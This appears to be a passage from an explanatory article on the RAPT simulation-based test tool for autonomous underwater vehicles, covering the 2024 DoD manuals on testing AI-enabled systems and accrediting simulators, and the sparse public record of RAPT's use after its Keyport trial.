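Two Department of Defense manuals on operational testing took effect on 9 December 2024. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out responsibilities and procedures for testing autonomous systems and systems that use AI. *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) covers how simulators are checked and accredited for operational tests, and replaces memoranda from 2002 and 2016. A team that wanted to use a RAPT map as evidence in an operational test would therefore have to justify both the search and the simulator used to make the map.

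### RAPT since the trial

APL left the software at Keyport after the trial, and Mullins wrote in 2018 that the site would use it to design more tests of underwater vehicles. There is little public record of what followed. APL later studied surface vessels in simulation. In 2023, Uncrewed Systems Technology reported on collision-regulation tests but didn't say whether any of them took place on the water.

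The 2025 guidebook still lists RAPT among the Pentagon's recommended resources, but it refers readers to APL's 2017 article and gives no newer results. No public account of a second live trial has turned up. There may have been one, since the Navy has no obligation to publish such tests, but the Keyport results are the only live ones available for judging the tool.
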